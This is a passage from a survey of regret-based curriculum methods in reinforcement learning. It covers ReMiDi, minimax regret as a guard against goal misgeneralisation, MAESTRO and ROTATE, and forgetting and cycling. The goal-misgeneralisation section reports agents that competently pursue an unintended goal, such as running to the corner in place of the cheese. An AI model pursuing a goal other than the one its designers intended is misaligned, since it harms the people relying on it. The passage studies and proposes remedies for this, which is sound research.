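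If the student turns left with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. The larger regret is smallest when q is one half, where both equal 1. This regret is irreducible because the two levels look the same to the agent but need different actions, so no single policy can remove it from both. Each T-maze is easy for a policy that happens to turn toward the goal, unlike an impossible maze, where the regret is zero.

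The other levels are ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the regret on them is at most 0.9. We also assume that one policy can solve all of these mazes. The table compares three policies by their largest regret on each kind of level.

| Policy | T-maze, goal on left | T-maze, goal on right | Ordinary mazes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves all ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
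| Turns at random, solves no ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Turns at random, solves all ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two policies that turn at random are equally good by minimax regret, although one of them can't solve any ordinary mazes. Once the student turns at random in T-mazes, the teacher gets the highest regret by offering each T-maze half the time. It stops offering ordinary mazes, so the student stops improving on them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Whether the student can solve ordinary mazes by then depends on chance and on its initial network weights. Encouraging the teacher to vary its choices would bring back some ordinary mazes, but the teacher would still spend much of the training on T-mazes, where the student has nothing left to learn.

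Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate how much irreducible regret weakens the guarantee. They take the lowest worst-case regret an agent can achieve across all levels and subtract the irreducible regret on the levels where the agent will be used. The result is a bound on how far the agent's average return on those levels may fall below the best possible, even after perfect training. If the agent will be used only in ordinary mazes, the bound is 1 − 0 = 1. The highest possible return in those mazes is 0.9, so the guarantee is empty. The researchers suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' could solve this problem.

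### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

The refinement keeps what the student has learned on the highest-regret levels and then continues training on the others. Beukman and colleagues call the resulting standard Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP). In its ideal form, the procedure is:

1. Train a student and a maximum-regret teacher until they reach equilibrium.
2. Set aside all the levels that this teacher offers.
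3. Fix the student's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that it could experience on those levels.
4. Train the student with a new teacher that can offer only the remaining levels. The student can change its behaviour only for other histories.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every level has been offered by one of the teachers.

In the example, the student first learns to turn at random in T-mazes, and step 3 holds this behaviour fixed. The next teacher must offer ordinary mazes, which look different from T-mazes, so the student can learn to solve them.

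Beukman and colleagues prove three things about each new round. The student's policy is still a minimax-regret policy over all levels. Its regret on the levels set aside earlier stays exactly the same. And its largest regret on the remaining levels, Θ_rest, doesn't rise:

max over θ in Θ_rest of Regret(π_new, θ) ≤ max over θ in Θ_rest of Regret(π_old, θ)

The student can always keep its old policy, so it never has to accept a worse result. This prevents failures from moving to the levels set aside, but not to the remaining levels. If two remaining levels have regrets of 0.9 and 0.1, the next round could change both to 0.5. The largest regret would fall, but the student would do worse on a level it had nearly mastered.

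Keeping earlier behaviour fixed also has a drawback. If an ordinary maze starts with the same view as a T-maze, the student still has to make its first turn there at random. But letting the student reconsider its behaviour as it goes along can destroy the original guarantee. In another example from the paper, the student has to bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a clue that is right 99 per cent of the time. Following the clue gains $98 on average in either level, for a regret of 2. If the student applies minimax regret again after seeing the clue, it bets at random, because both levels are still possible and the rule doesn't use their probabilities. Its regret in the original problem then rises from 2 to 100.

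A BLP policy is called "Bayesian" because, for every history it can reach, it acts like an agent that has beliefs about which level it is in, updates them by the rules of probability and makes the best choice given those beliefs.

### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) puts this into practice with a series of teachers. Beukman and colleagues built it on robust PLR, with a separate level buffer for each teacher. The maze experiments used four buffers of 256 levels, and ReMiDi moved to the next buffer after 1,000 rounds of replay. It rejects a new level if the student's whole episode could also have happened on a level in an earlier buffer. If only part of the episode matches, it can keep the level, but the student learns only from the part that differs.

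The experiments compared ReMiDi with robust PLR on tasks designed to have irreducible regret. Both methods used the true regret as the score, or a close substitute in the robot experiments, so errors in the usual regret estimates can't explain the differences in their results.

The simplest task had six levels, each requiring a single choice between two actions. When every level looked different, ordinary maximum-regret training reached zero regret on all of them. In a second version, the levels looked alike in pairs. The lowest worst-case regret that any policy could achieve was then 1 on one pair and 0.175 on each of the other two. Ordinary training soon offered only the pair with a regret of 1 and didn't reach 0.175 on the others. ReMiDi reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret on all three pairs.

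In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes and the rest were ordinary mazes with 25 walls. Robust PLR came to train almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out mazes. ReMiDi used T-mazes in its first buffer and then moved on to ordinary ones, and its students solved more of the held-out mazes. In another version, half of the levels blindfolded the student by replacing everything it saw with zeros. Robust PLR trained mostly on these levels, yet its students solved many of the test mazes, though ReMiDi again did better.

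The clearest case of stalled learning is a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels, the student can see which lever is correct, and the reward is +1 for choosing it and −1 for choosing any other. On the rest, the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. At best, the student can guess on these levels, which leaves a regret of about 19.7. A student that gets every visible answer wrong has a regret of only 2 on those levels, so learning to get them right would not reduce its largest regret. When the answer was hidden, students trained with ReMiDi and with robust PLR both picked the correct lever about one time in 64. When it was visible, ReMiDi's students always chose correctly, while robust PLR's failed because they had almost never trained on such levels.

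The last experiment used four simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its movements. On others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of +10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the average return when the robots walked without distortion. The minimax method is robust PLR, but scores levels by low return instead of high regret.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax | ReMiDi |
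|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

### Practical costs and how often learning stalls

ReMiDi must check whether the student's experience so far could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues do this by repeating the student's actions on every level in the earlier buffers, which takes more computation as the buffers grow. This works only if the same actions on a level always have the same results. If the results are partly random, the level would have to include the random seed, or another model would have to learn how likely each history is.

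The practical version also loses some of the theoretical guarantee. The ideal procedure could need as many rounds as there are levels, and each round has to reach equilibrium, whereas ReMiDi runs a few rounds of fixed length. It also uses one network for all rounds, so training on later levels can change the student's behaviour on earlier ones. Continuing to replay the earlier buffers could prevent this, but ReMiDi doesn't do so, to keep the method simple.

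It is unclear how often regret stagnation occurs outside tasks built to produce it. Beukman and colleagues say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on every level. They also suggest imperfect estimates of regret make stagnation less of a problem, but this depends on the estimate. In a T-maze, a student that turns at random expects an average return of 0, and its best past return is 1, so MaxMC stays at 1 and would keep favouring T-mazes. SFL would keep choosing them too, because the student succeeds half the time, which puts learnability at its maximum of 0.25. But in the lever game, the student finds a hidden answer only one time in 64, so learnability is about 0.015 and SFL would favour the visible levels until the student had nearly mastered them.

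## Can regret-based training stop an agent from learning the wrong goal?

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills on new levels but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

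The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct throughout. DeepMind (2022) contrasts this failure with specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that regret-based training can stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Their main example is a maze in which a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "get the cheese" usually lead to the same behaviour. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in the rare mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, which we will call separating levels.

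### Why average return can miss the wrong goal

Suppose that 1 per cent of the training mazes are separating levels. If we ignore the small discount for time, a mouse that always goes for the cheese earns an average of 1, and a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it could produce either mouse. If the cheese is always away from the corner in deployment, the corner-seeking mouse earns almost nothing.

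Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem generalises this example. On an ordinary level, every policy that is perfect for the wrong goal is also perfect for the intended one. On a separating level, some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share when the agent is in use. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If

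α ≤ ε

then that policy may pursue the wrong goal perfectly wherever it is used, and its average return there may be more than βC below the best. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which policy the agent actually learns depends on other things, such as which one is easier to learn.

### What minimax regret guarantees

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of almost 1 on a separating maze, however rare such mazes are. A maximum-regret teacher would therefore give it only those mazes, and the mouse would have to go to the cheese to get any reward.

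The second theorem concerns policies whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. If π is such a policy, then for any mixture Λ of levels from the level space,

U(π, Λ) ≥ max over π′ of U(π′, Λ) − ε

Because the mouse sees the whole maze, a single policy can act perfectly on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. The regret of π is therefore at most ε on each level, and its average regret over any mixture is also at most ε. This proof doesn't depend on what the wrong goal is, so the designer doesn't need to know it. If the agent can't see the whole level, irreducible regret weakens the guarantee, as in the T-mazes.

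Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of the best return on every possible mixture, its largest regret must be within ε of the smallest achievable. A mixture can consist of a single level, so one level with a regret above ε would break the condition. Protection against every change in the mixture of levels therefore requires minimax regret. The result applies to the final policy however the agent learned it, so other training methods could also find a suitable policy. Someone who expects only one particular change may not need such a strong guarantee.

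The two theorems use the same ε, but getting within ε of the optimum on every level is much harder than getting within ε on average. Experiments are needed to test whether real training methods come close enough.

### Experiments in three environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid:

- **Cheese in the corner.** This is the example above.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The maze also contains a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. The cheese is on the dish in ordinary levels and away from it in separating ones.
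- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key first wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with no separating levels and with only separating levels. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL, each of which used one of two scores. The estimated score was the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return there. The exact score replaced that highest return with the best possible return, which a program computed from shortest paths.

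The researchers then tested the agents on 256 separating levels. They measured average return, so the results show the share of separating levels at which performance fell, but not how often each agent chose the intended goal.

| Environment | Share at which domain randomisation succeeded | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
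| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares than domain randomisation |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation with the estimated score, but succeeded at every share with the exact score |

ACCEL with the exact score did best overall, succeeding in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 was separating. Robust PLR with the estimated score was the least robust of the regret-based combinations.

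The agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal. Agents that did badly on separating levels still did well on ordinary ones, and on separating levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

Longer training helped domain randomisation only a little. In the dish mazes, with 1 separating level in 1,000, its agents gradually learned the right goal after 200 million steps. When separating levels were rarer, even 1,500 million steps weren't enough to match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step, so extra computing time doesn't explain their advantage in those cases.

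Agents trained with versions of robust PLR and ACCEL that favoured the levels with the lowest return did badly even on ordinary levels. In the corner mazes, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were unsolvable at most of the shares tested, compared with about 18 per cent of newly generated ordinary levels.

### How rare levels become common in training

A corner-seeking mouse has no regret on ordinary mazes, so separating mazes get the highest priority in the buffer and the mouse trains on them repeatedly. Robust PLR can only replay the separating mazes it has drawn, while ACCEL can also copy them and change the walls or the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary maze into a separating one. When 1 in 100,000 mazes was separating, the batch size and length of training imply that ACCEL drew only about 16 of them per run, so it must have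 relied heavily on copies.

When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, its agents learned the right goal even though the generator never produced a maze that separated the goals. The method therefore depends less on the generator happening to produce such a maze, but the designer still has to make the cheese movable. A designer who suspects that the cheese's position matters could instead use domain randomisation and place it at random in a tenth of the mazes. Regret-based training is more useful when the simulator can vary many things and nobody knows which of them will separate the goals.

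The teacher also needs a good estimate of regret. Like most scores in use, the estimated regret is zero on levels that the agent has never solved. A corner-seeking mouse may sometimes reach the cheese by accident, but in separating levels of keys and chests, an agent is much less likely to get a high return by chance because there are so few chests. ACCEL with the estimated score didn't increase the share of separating levels in this environment, and its edits probably filled the buffer with more levels whose scores were wrongly high.

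SFL could have a similar problem, because learnability is also zero on such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test SFL but suggest it might help if it leads to more training on separating levels.

PAIRED's estimate of regret can also be wrong if the teacher learns which agent is the antagonist. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), such a teacher starts to give the antagonist trivial tasks and the protagonist impossible ones. The estimated regret is then high, but training could not fix the protagonist's failures.

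Even successful training left some failures. The researchers took one agent from each version of the corner experiment and tested it in 122 copies of the same maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Agents trained with the more advanced methods went for the cheese in more of these places, but some still failed to do so in certain places, even though the cheese was reachable.

### Why agents learn the wrong goal first

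The amount of variety an agent needs differs a good deal between environments. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test with the corner maze, confining the cheese in separating levels to a region around the corner. Agents trained with domain randomisation did poorly on unrestricted mazes for every size of region, but the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

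How noticeable each object is also matters. In the main dish experiment, the mouse's observations included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When each position appeared once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with few separating levels. Its poor results at low shares of separating levels in this environment are therefore partly due to the researchers' deliberate choice to repeat the dish's position. The regret-based methods did about equally well however many times the position was repeated.

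The agent may also learn to seek the corner because that is simpler than seeking the cheese. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in a version of the corner maze with no inner walls. In one typical run, the agent first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese only if it could do so on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. It spent a long time in each of the first two stages, although the cheese was at a random position in more than half of the episodes.

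Elliott and colleagues explain this with a theory of an idealised learner that balances regret against complexity. After n episodes, the learner can prefer a simpler policy to a better one if

extra complexity of the better policy > (n / log n) × extra regret of the simpler policy

In the corner maze, the extra regret of seeking the corner is roughly proportional to the share of separating levels, so a teacher that makes these levels ten times as common should let the learner switch after about a tenth as much experience. The experiments didn't test this prediction because they used fixed mixtures of levels. How closely the theory describes the training of real neural networks also remains unclear.

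A goal that an agent learns early can also survive later training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 96 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and then another. When the agents later chose between pairs of objects, they still valued features of the first goal, even those the second goal didn't share. Each maze in the second stage contained only the new goal, so the old preference never reduced the agent's reward. This fits the argument for separating levels, in which the agent must give up one goal to reach the other.

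### When the reward or the levels are wrong

The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct on separating levels, which may not be true because designers are more likely to overlook rare cases when they write a reward. Suppose that in a few mazes the cheese is in a trap, and the designer wants the mouse to leave it alone but has written a reward of 1 for any cheese. A mouse that avoids the trap then has high regret under the written reward, so the teacher would show it more mazes with traps until it learned to take the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain on such levels.

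Even with a correct reward, regret doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that an agent can fall short of the best possible result and still be better than no agent. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and an agent earns 0.8, so its regret is 0.2. The agent is useful if the return without it would be 0.5, but harmful if that return would be 0.95. A regret bound of ε therefore rules out serious harm only if ε is small compared with the value the agent could destroy.

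The level space must also contain separating levels. If the simulator can't move the cheese, the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret on every level and so meets the minimax-regret standard. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024), in which agents try to detect unfamiliar situations in CoinRun and ask an expert what to do. This approach doesn't require separating levels in training, but the agent has to notice that something has changed, which may be difficult if it has learned to ignore the coin.

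## What changes when other agents are part of the environment?

When other agents share the environment with the student, a level's difficulty also depends on how they behave. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, point out that an empty map may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while a map with winding corridors may be hardest against a defensive one. A teacher that chooses the map and the opponent separately can therefore miss the student's worst failures.

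Suppose a student plays three quarters of its games on an open field and the rest in a maze. On either map, it faces an attacker three quarters of the time and an ambusher otherwise. The table shows its regret for each pair of map and opponent, with averages weighted by how often each map or opponent comes up.

| | Attacker (75%) | Ambusher (25%) | Average for the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field (75%) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
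| Maze (25%) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average for the opponent | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chose the map and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, would pick the open field and the attacker, where the regret is 0.5. It would miss the worst pair, the ambusher in the maze, where the regret is 0.9. With two maps and two opponents, the worst pair can leave out both the map and the opponent that are worst on average only if some come up more often than others. With more maps and opponents, this can happen even if all are equally common. In an example from Samvelyan and colleagues with four maps and three opponents, separate choices lead to a pair with a regret of 0.4, while the worst pair has a regret of 0.6.

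### How MAESTRO chooses levels and opponents together

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning) extends robust PLR to two-player competitive games. Its formal setting, the underspecified partially observable stochastic game, is an underspecified POMDP with n agents:

M = ⟨n, A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, with T : S × Aⁿ × Θ → Δ(S)

The next state now depends on the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own observations and rewards. Write U(π, π′, θ) for the student's expected return on level θ when it follows policy π and its co-player follows π′. The aim is to find the π that minimises

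max over θ and π′ of [ max over π* of U(π*, π′, θ) − U(π, π′, θ) ]

Regret therefore compares the student with the best possible play on that level against that particular co-player.

The co-players are past copies of the student, and each has its own buffer of levels. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a co-player, usually the one whose buffer contains the level with the highest estimated regret.
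2. It decides at random whether to replay a level from that co-player's buffer or try a new random one.
3. The student plays the level against the co-player. As in robust PLR, it learns only from replayed levels.
4. The program estimates the student's regret and updates the co-player's buffer, which holds up to 1,000 levels.
5. After many episodes, the program adds a frozen copy of the student to the population, with an empty buffer.

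Every co-player has some chance of being selected in step 1. With ten co-players and the setting used in the experiments, the top one has a 91 per cent chance and each of the others has 1 per cent.

Freezing the copies makes the scores more reliable. If the student played against its current self, a level's score would become outdated whenever the opponent changed. Meeting old opponents also helps prevent cycling.

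### What MAESTRO guarantees

Samvelyan and colleagues prove a guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, where the student plays as well as it can on the teacher's pairs of levels and co-players, and the teacher chooses the pairs with the highest regret. The student's policy is then part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which the co-player knows which level it is on and the student has only its usual observations. In this equilibrium, neither player could do better on average over the teacher's levels by changing only its own strategy. If both players can see everything, the co-player loses this advantage, and the student plays a Nash equilibrium strategy on each level the teacher offers.

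Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when training would reach such an equilibrium. Their proof also assumes that the co-player that gives the student the highest regret is the one that plays best against the student, which isn't always true. Suppose one opponent tags the student at once, whatever the student does. The student's regret is zero because no policy could do better. Another opponent hides in a maze and never tries to tag the student. If the student never finds it, the student's regret is high, although this opponent is harmless. A regret-maximising teacher would choose the second opponent. That choice is useful for training but violates the proof's assumption.

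### Results in LaserTag and car racing

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in two games. In LaserTag, two agents move around a grid with walls and try to tag each other with a beam. Each sees only the 5 × 5 patch in front of it. When one agent tags the other, it gains 1 point, its opponent loses 1 point and the episode ends. In MultiCarRacing, two cars race round a track, and the first to reach each section gets twice the reward of the second. Both games limit what the agents can see, so the stronger guarantee doesn't apply to either. Even the basic guarantee doesn't apply to MultiCarRacing, because the game isn't zero-sum.

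The researchers compared MAESTRO with six other methods, which combined two ways of choosing levels with three ways of choosing opponents. The levels came from domain randomisation or robust PLR. The opponents came from one of the following:

- **Self-play.** The student plays against its current self.
- **Fictitious self-play.** It plays against all its past copies equally often.
- **Prioritised fictitious self-play.** It plays more often against the past copies that it finds hardest to beat.

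Agents trained by the different methods then played each other on 13 hand-designed LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks. The agents had not seen these levels, tracks or opponents in training. The researchers used ten LaserTag agents and five racing agents per method, and compared each pair of methods over 6,500 LaserTag episodes and 2,625 races.

MAESTRO's agents had the highest average return in LaserTag. In racing, they outperformed the agents of all six other methods and spent less time on the grass. On average over four LaserTag levels and three tracks, they also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates. But all these opponents were trained with fairly similar methods, so an opponent trained to beat MAESTRO's agents might still find weaknesses.

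The researchers also measured the final student's regret on 16 random levels against each co-player in the population. In both games, choosing the worst level and the worst co-player separately would have missed the pair with the highest regret. MAESTRO also selected different levels as the opponents improved. In LaserTag, the mazes grew at first, but once stronger opponents joined the population, MAESTRO shifted to smaller, densely walled grids where the agents met sooner.

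To test how much the choice of co-player mattered, Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with two simpler versions. One picked co-players at random, and the other picked them by how often they beat the student. Over ten training runs per method, agents trained with full MAESTRO learned faster and were more robust than those trained with either simpler version. Both simpler versions kept a separate buffer for each co-player, so the test doesn't show how much those buffers contributed.

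### Coordinating with unfamiliar partners

In cooperative games, agents share a reward, and an agent can fail because it doesn't know its partner's habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two agents must move to different green squares. Agents that train together may settle on a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down". They then fail with a partner that learned the opposite rule.

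The usual test is Overcooked, a game where two cooks put onions in a pot, then plate and serve the soup. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapts MAESTRO to this game. Its teacher ranks levels by the team's return instead of regret. It favours the co-player whose buffer contains the lowest-return level, and then the lowest-return levels in that buffer.

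You et al. trained agents on 6,000 small kitchens and tested them in five new ones. The partner was a program tuned to imitate human players. Agents trained with the return-based teacher earned more reward in all five kitchens than those trained with MAESTRO, robust PLR or domain randomisation. Robust PLR also improved in all five when it scored kitchens by return instead of estimated regret. Each method had only three training runs.

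The researchers then asked 20 people to play with the agents. The return-based method's agents earned the highest average reward in all but the hardest of the five kitchens. Participants also ranked them as the most collaborative and the most enjoyable to play with.

### Why regret is harder to use with partners

You and colleagues argue that regret conflicts with the aims of cooperation. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, give a reason to doubt this. They define cooperative regret as

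Regret(π, π′) = U(BR(π′), π′) − U(π, π′)

where BR(π′) is the best response to partner π′, meaning the policy that gets the highest return with it. For a fixed mix of partners, the first term doesn't depend on the student. Reducing the student's average regret is therefore the same as raising its average return.

Regret may instead have done poorly in Overcooked because of how You and colleagues estimated it. They used positive value loss, which can be low when the student does badly. MAESTRO's buffers filled with easier kitchens as training went on, much as Rutherford and colleagues found for PLR and ACCEL.

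Even so, regret and return can lead a teacher to choose very different partners:

| Partner | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the only doorway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow beginner | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Expert with unfamiliar habits | 200 | 60 | 140 |

A return-based teacher would pick the partner that blocks the doorway, even though the student can't learn to do better with it. A minimax teacher has the same weakness with impossible mazes. You et al. reduced the problem by using a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach everything they needed. They acknowledge that their teacher can still choose pairs that are too hard to learn from, and they suggest trying a score such as learnability.

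A regret-based teacher would correctly pick the expert, but only if its regret calculation uses the achievable return of 200. Finding that return requires finding the best response to each partner, usually by training another agent.

If the teacher also trains the partners, it can raise regret by making them uncooperative. Wang, Rahman and colleagues describe a robot cook that works well until someone comes too close, then stops for the rest of the episode. The best response to this robot is to keep a distance, which earns the pair a high return. A student that gets too close has high regret, but nothing it does can help once the robot has stopped, so it may learn little from such a partner.

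ROTATE rewards partners for staying useful. From every situation a partner reaches in training, some other agent should still be able to earn a high return with it. The researchers tested this in a five-turn game where one action ends the game with a penalty. Partners trained only to maximise regret from the start of the game chose the game-ending action almost every time in more than a third of the possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

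ROTATE was tested on six tasks, a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, and had the highest average return with unfamiliar partners in five of them. The other methods included PAIRED and a minimax teacher, which picked partners that led to low returns. The minimax teacher came first in a kitchen where each cook could work alone, but it did worst in the foraging game and in a kitchen where the cooks had to work together. ROTATE varies only the partner, so the experiments don't show how it would do if the kitchen changed too.

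Some regret is also irreducible. Suppose two agents must each pick one of two objects at the same time, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second. If the student can't tell which partner it has, the best it can do is choose at random, which leaves a regret of one half with each. A teacher that keeps choosing the worst partner could get stuck, just as in the T-mazes. ROTATE avoids this by training the student equally often with every partner it has generated so far.

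### Varied kitchens and partners without a teacher

Varying only the levels can also help an agent cooperate with new partners. Jha and colleagues trained agents with copies of themselves in a huge variety of random kitchens. These agents could cooperate with new partners in 100 new kitchens, while agents trained in a single kitchen by two established methods scored zero, even though one of those methods used many different training partners. When Jha and colleagues trained their own agents further in one kitchen, the agents improved there but got worse in new ones.

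In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the partners as well as the levels. They trained a population of partners in many environments and then trained a new agent with them. In a foraging game with unfamiliar partners and levels, this agent scored about twice as much as agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method. When 73 people played in two Overcooked kitchens, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored higher with them than agents trained by five earlier methods did, although it had never trained in either kitchen. The study didn't include a regret-based teacher, so it doesn't show whether choosing pairs of partners and levels adaptively would improve the results.

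Language models can now produce good partners without any curriculum of levels. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write policies as computer programs and improve each program by testing it with copies of itself. They then paired programs that the same model had written in separate runs. In six kitchens from a harder version of Overcooked, these pairs did better than pairs of agents trained by earlier methods. In one kitchen, pairs of programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 196 points, compared with 112 for the best earlier method and 36 for ordinary self-play. Chirra and colleagues didn't test the programs with human partners in Overcooked.

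## Do agents forget failures that were fixed earlier?

An agent can start failing again on levels it had learned to solve, through either forgetting or cycling. In forgetting, training on new levels changes network weights that an old skill depends on. This can happen with any sequence of levels, even one that a person wrote in advance. Cycling requires a teacher that reacts to the student. The teacher keeps switching to whatever the latest policy fails at, and each fix brings back an earlier failure.

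### How a hidden goal causes cycling

In a simpler version of the T-maze, the student chooses between two doors without seeing which one hides the goal. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the door with the goal and 0 otherwise, and then the episode ends.

A maximum-regret teacher and a student that trains only on the latest level then go round in circles:

| Round | Student's policy | Teacher's next level | Student's best response |
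|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always left | Goal on the right | Always right |
| 2 | Always right | Goal on the left | Always left |
| 3 | Always left | Goal on the right | Always right |

Each round removes one failure and brings back the other, so the largest regret is always 1.

Now suppose the program keeps a record of both levels, and the student looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. It settles on going left half the time, with a regret of one half on each level. The teacher can't raise this by switching levels, so the cycle stops. But the record alone isn't enough if the student only maximises its average return on an even mix of the two levels, because every policy then averages 0.5, including always going left. The teacher also has to show more of whichever level the student does worse on.

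If a sign showed where the goal was, one policy could solve both levels. A student that practised only one of them for a long time might still forget how to solve the other, but that forgetting would be avoidable. To tell avoidable forgetting from a conflict between the levels, an experimenter can train a copy of the student on both levels together. If the copy learns both, the levels don't conflict and the order of training caused the forgetting.

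### A Minecraft agent that kept losing the same skills

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) found a case that combined forgetting and cycling. They trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items on request in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools. They counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it more than 5 per cent of the time.

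The program chose items by learning progress, which is the recent change in the agent's success rate. It measured this as the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the success rate on each item. About 90 per cent of the sampling weight went to the 20 per cent of items with the most progress, with extra weight for items the agent rarely obtained.

The first version counted only improvements, which led to a repeating pattern:

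1. The agent got better at obtaining a surface item, such as a sapling, so the program requested it more often.
2. The agent spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items too, so the program requested those as well.
3. The agent spent less time underground and almost completely forgot how to obtain underground items when asked.
4. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the program noticed progress on underground items again, and the agent quickly relearned them.

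Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number of learned items dropped sharply each time. The quick recovery suggests that the network still had much of the skill.

The second version counted changes in either direction. If the fast average for an item is 0.3 and the slow one is 0.5, the first version gives the item a score of zero and the second gives it 0.2, before any extra weighting. The agent therefore got more practice on an item as soon as its performance on that item started to fall, and the cycles stopped. It learned 82 items, while the first version reached 79 at its best, so comparing only the best results would have hidden most of the difference. Choosing items at random, with the same exploration bonus, led to about 70.

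Kanitscheider and colleagues report only one run of each version, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though they say results varied little between runs. The method also has to detect forgetting early, because once the agent has failed at an item for long enough, both averages are zero and so is the measured progress.

Learning progress has an advantage over learnability when chance limits success. For example, the agent can obtain jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. Learnability therefore stays above zero even after the agent has learned all it can, while learning progress falls to zero.

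### Losing small puzzles while learning large ones

Forgetting also occurs when the curriculum moves steadily in one direction. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) trained a network to guide a search program through a Sokoban puzzle with 16 boxes. They started with versions that had two of the boxes and added another whenever the success rate had stopped improving for five rounds. The system solved the full puzzle in 9.1 hours, while neither a specialised Sokoban program nor a general planning program solved it within 24 hours.

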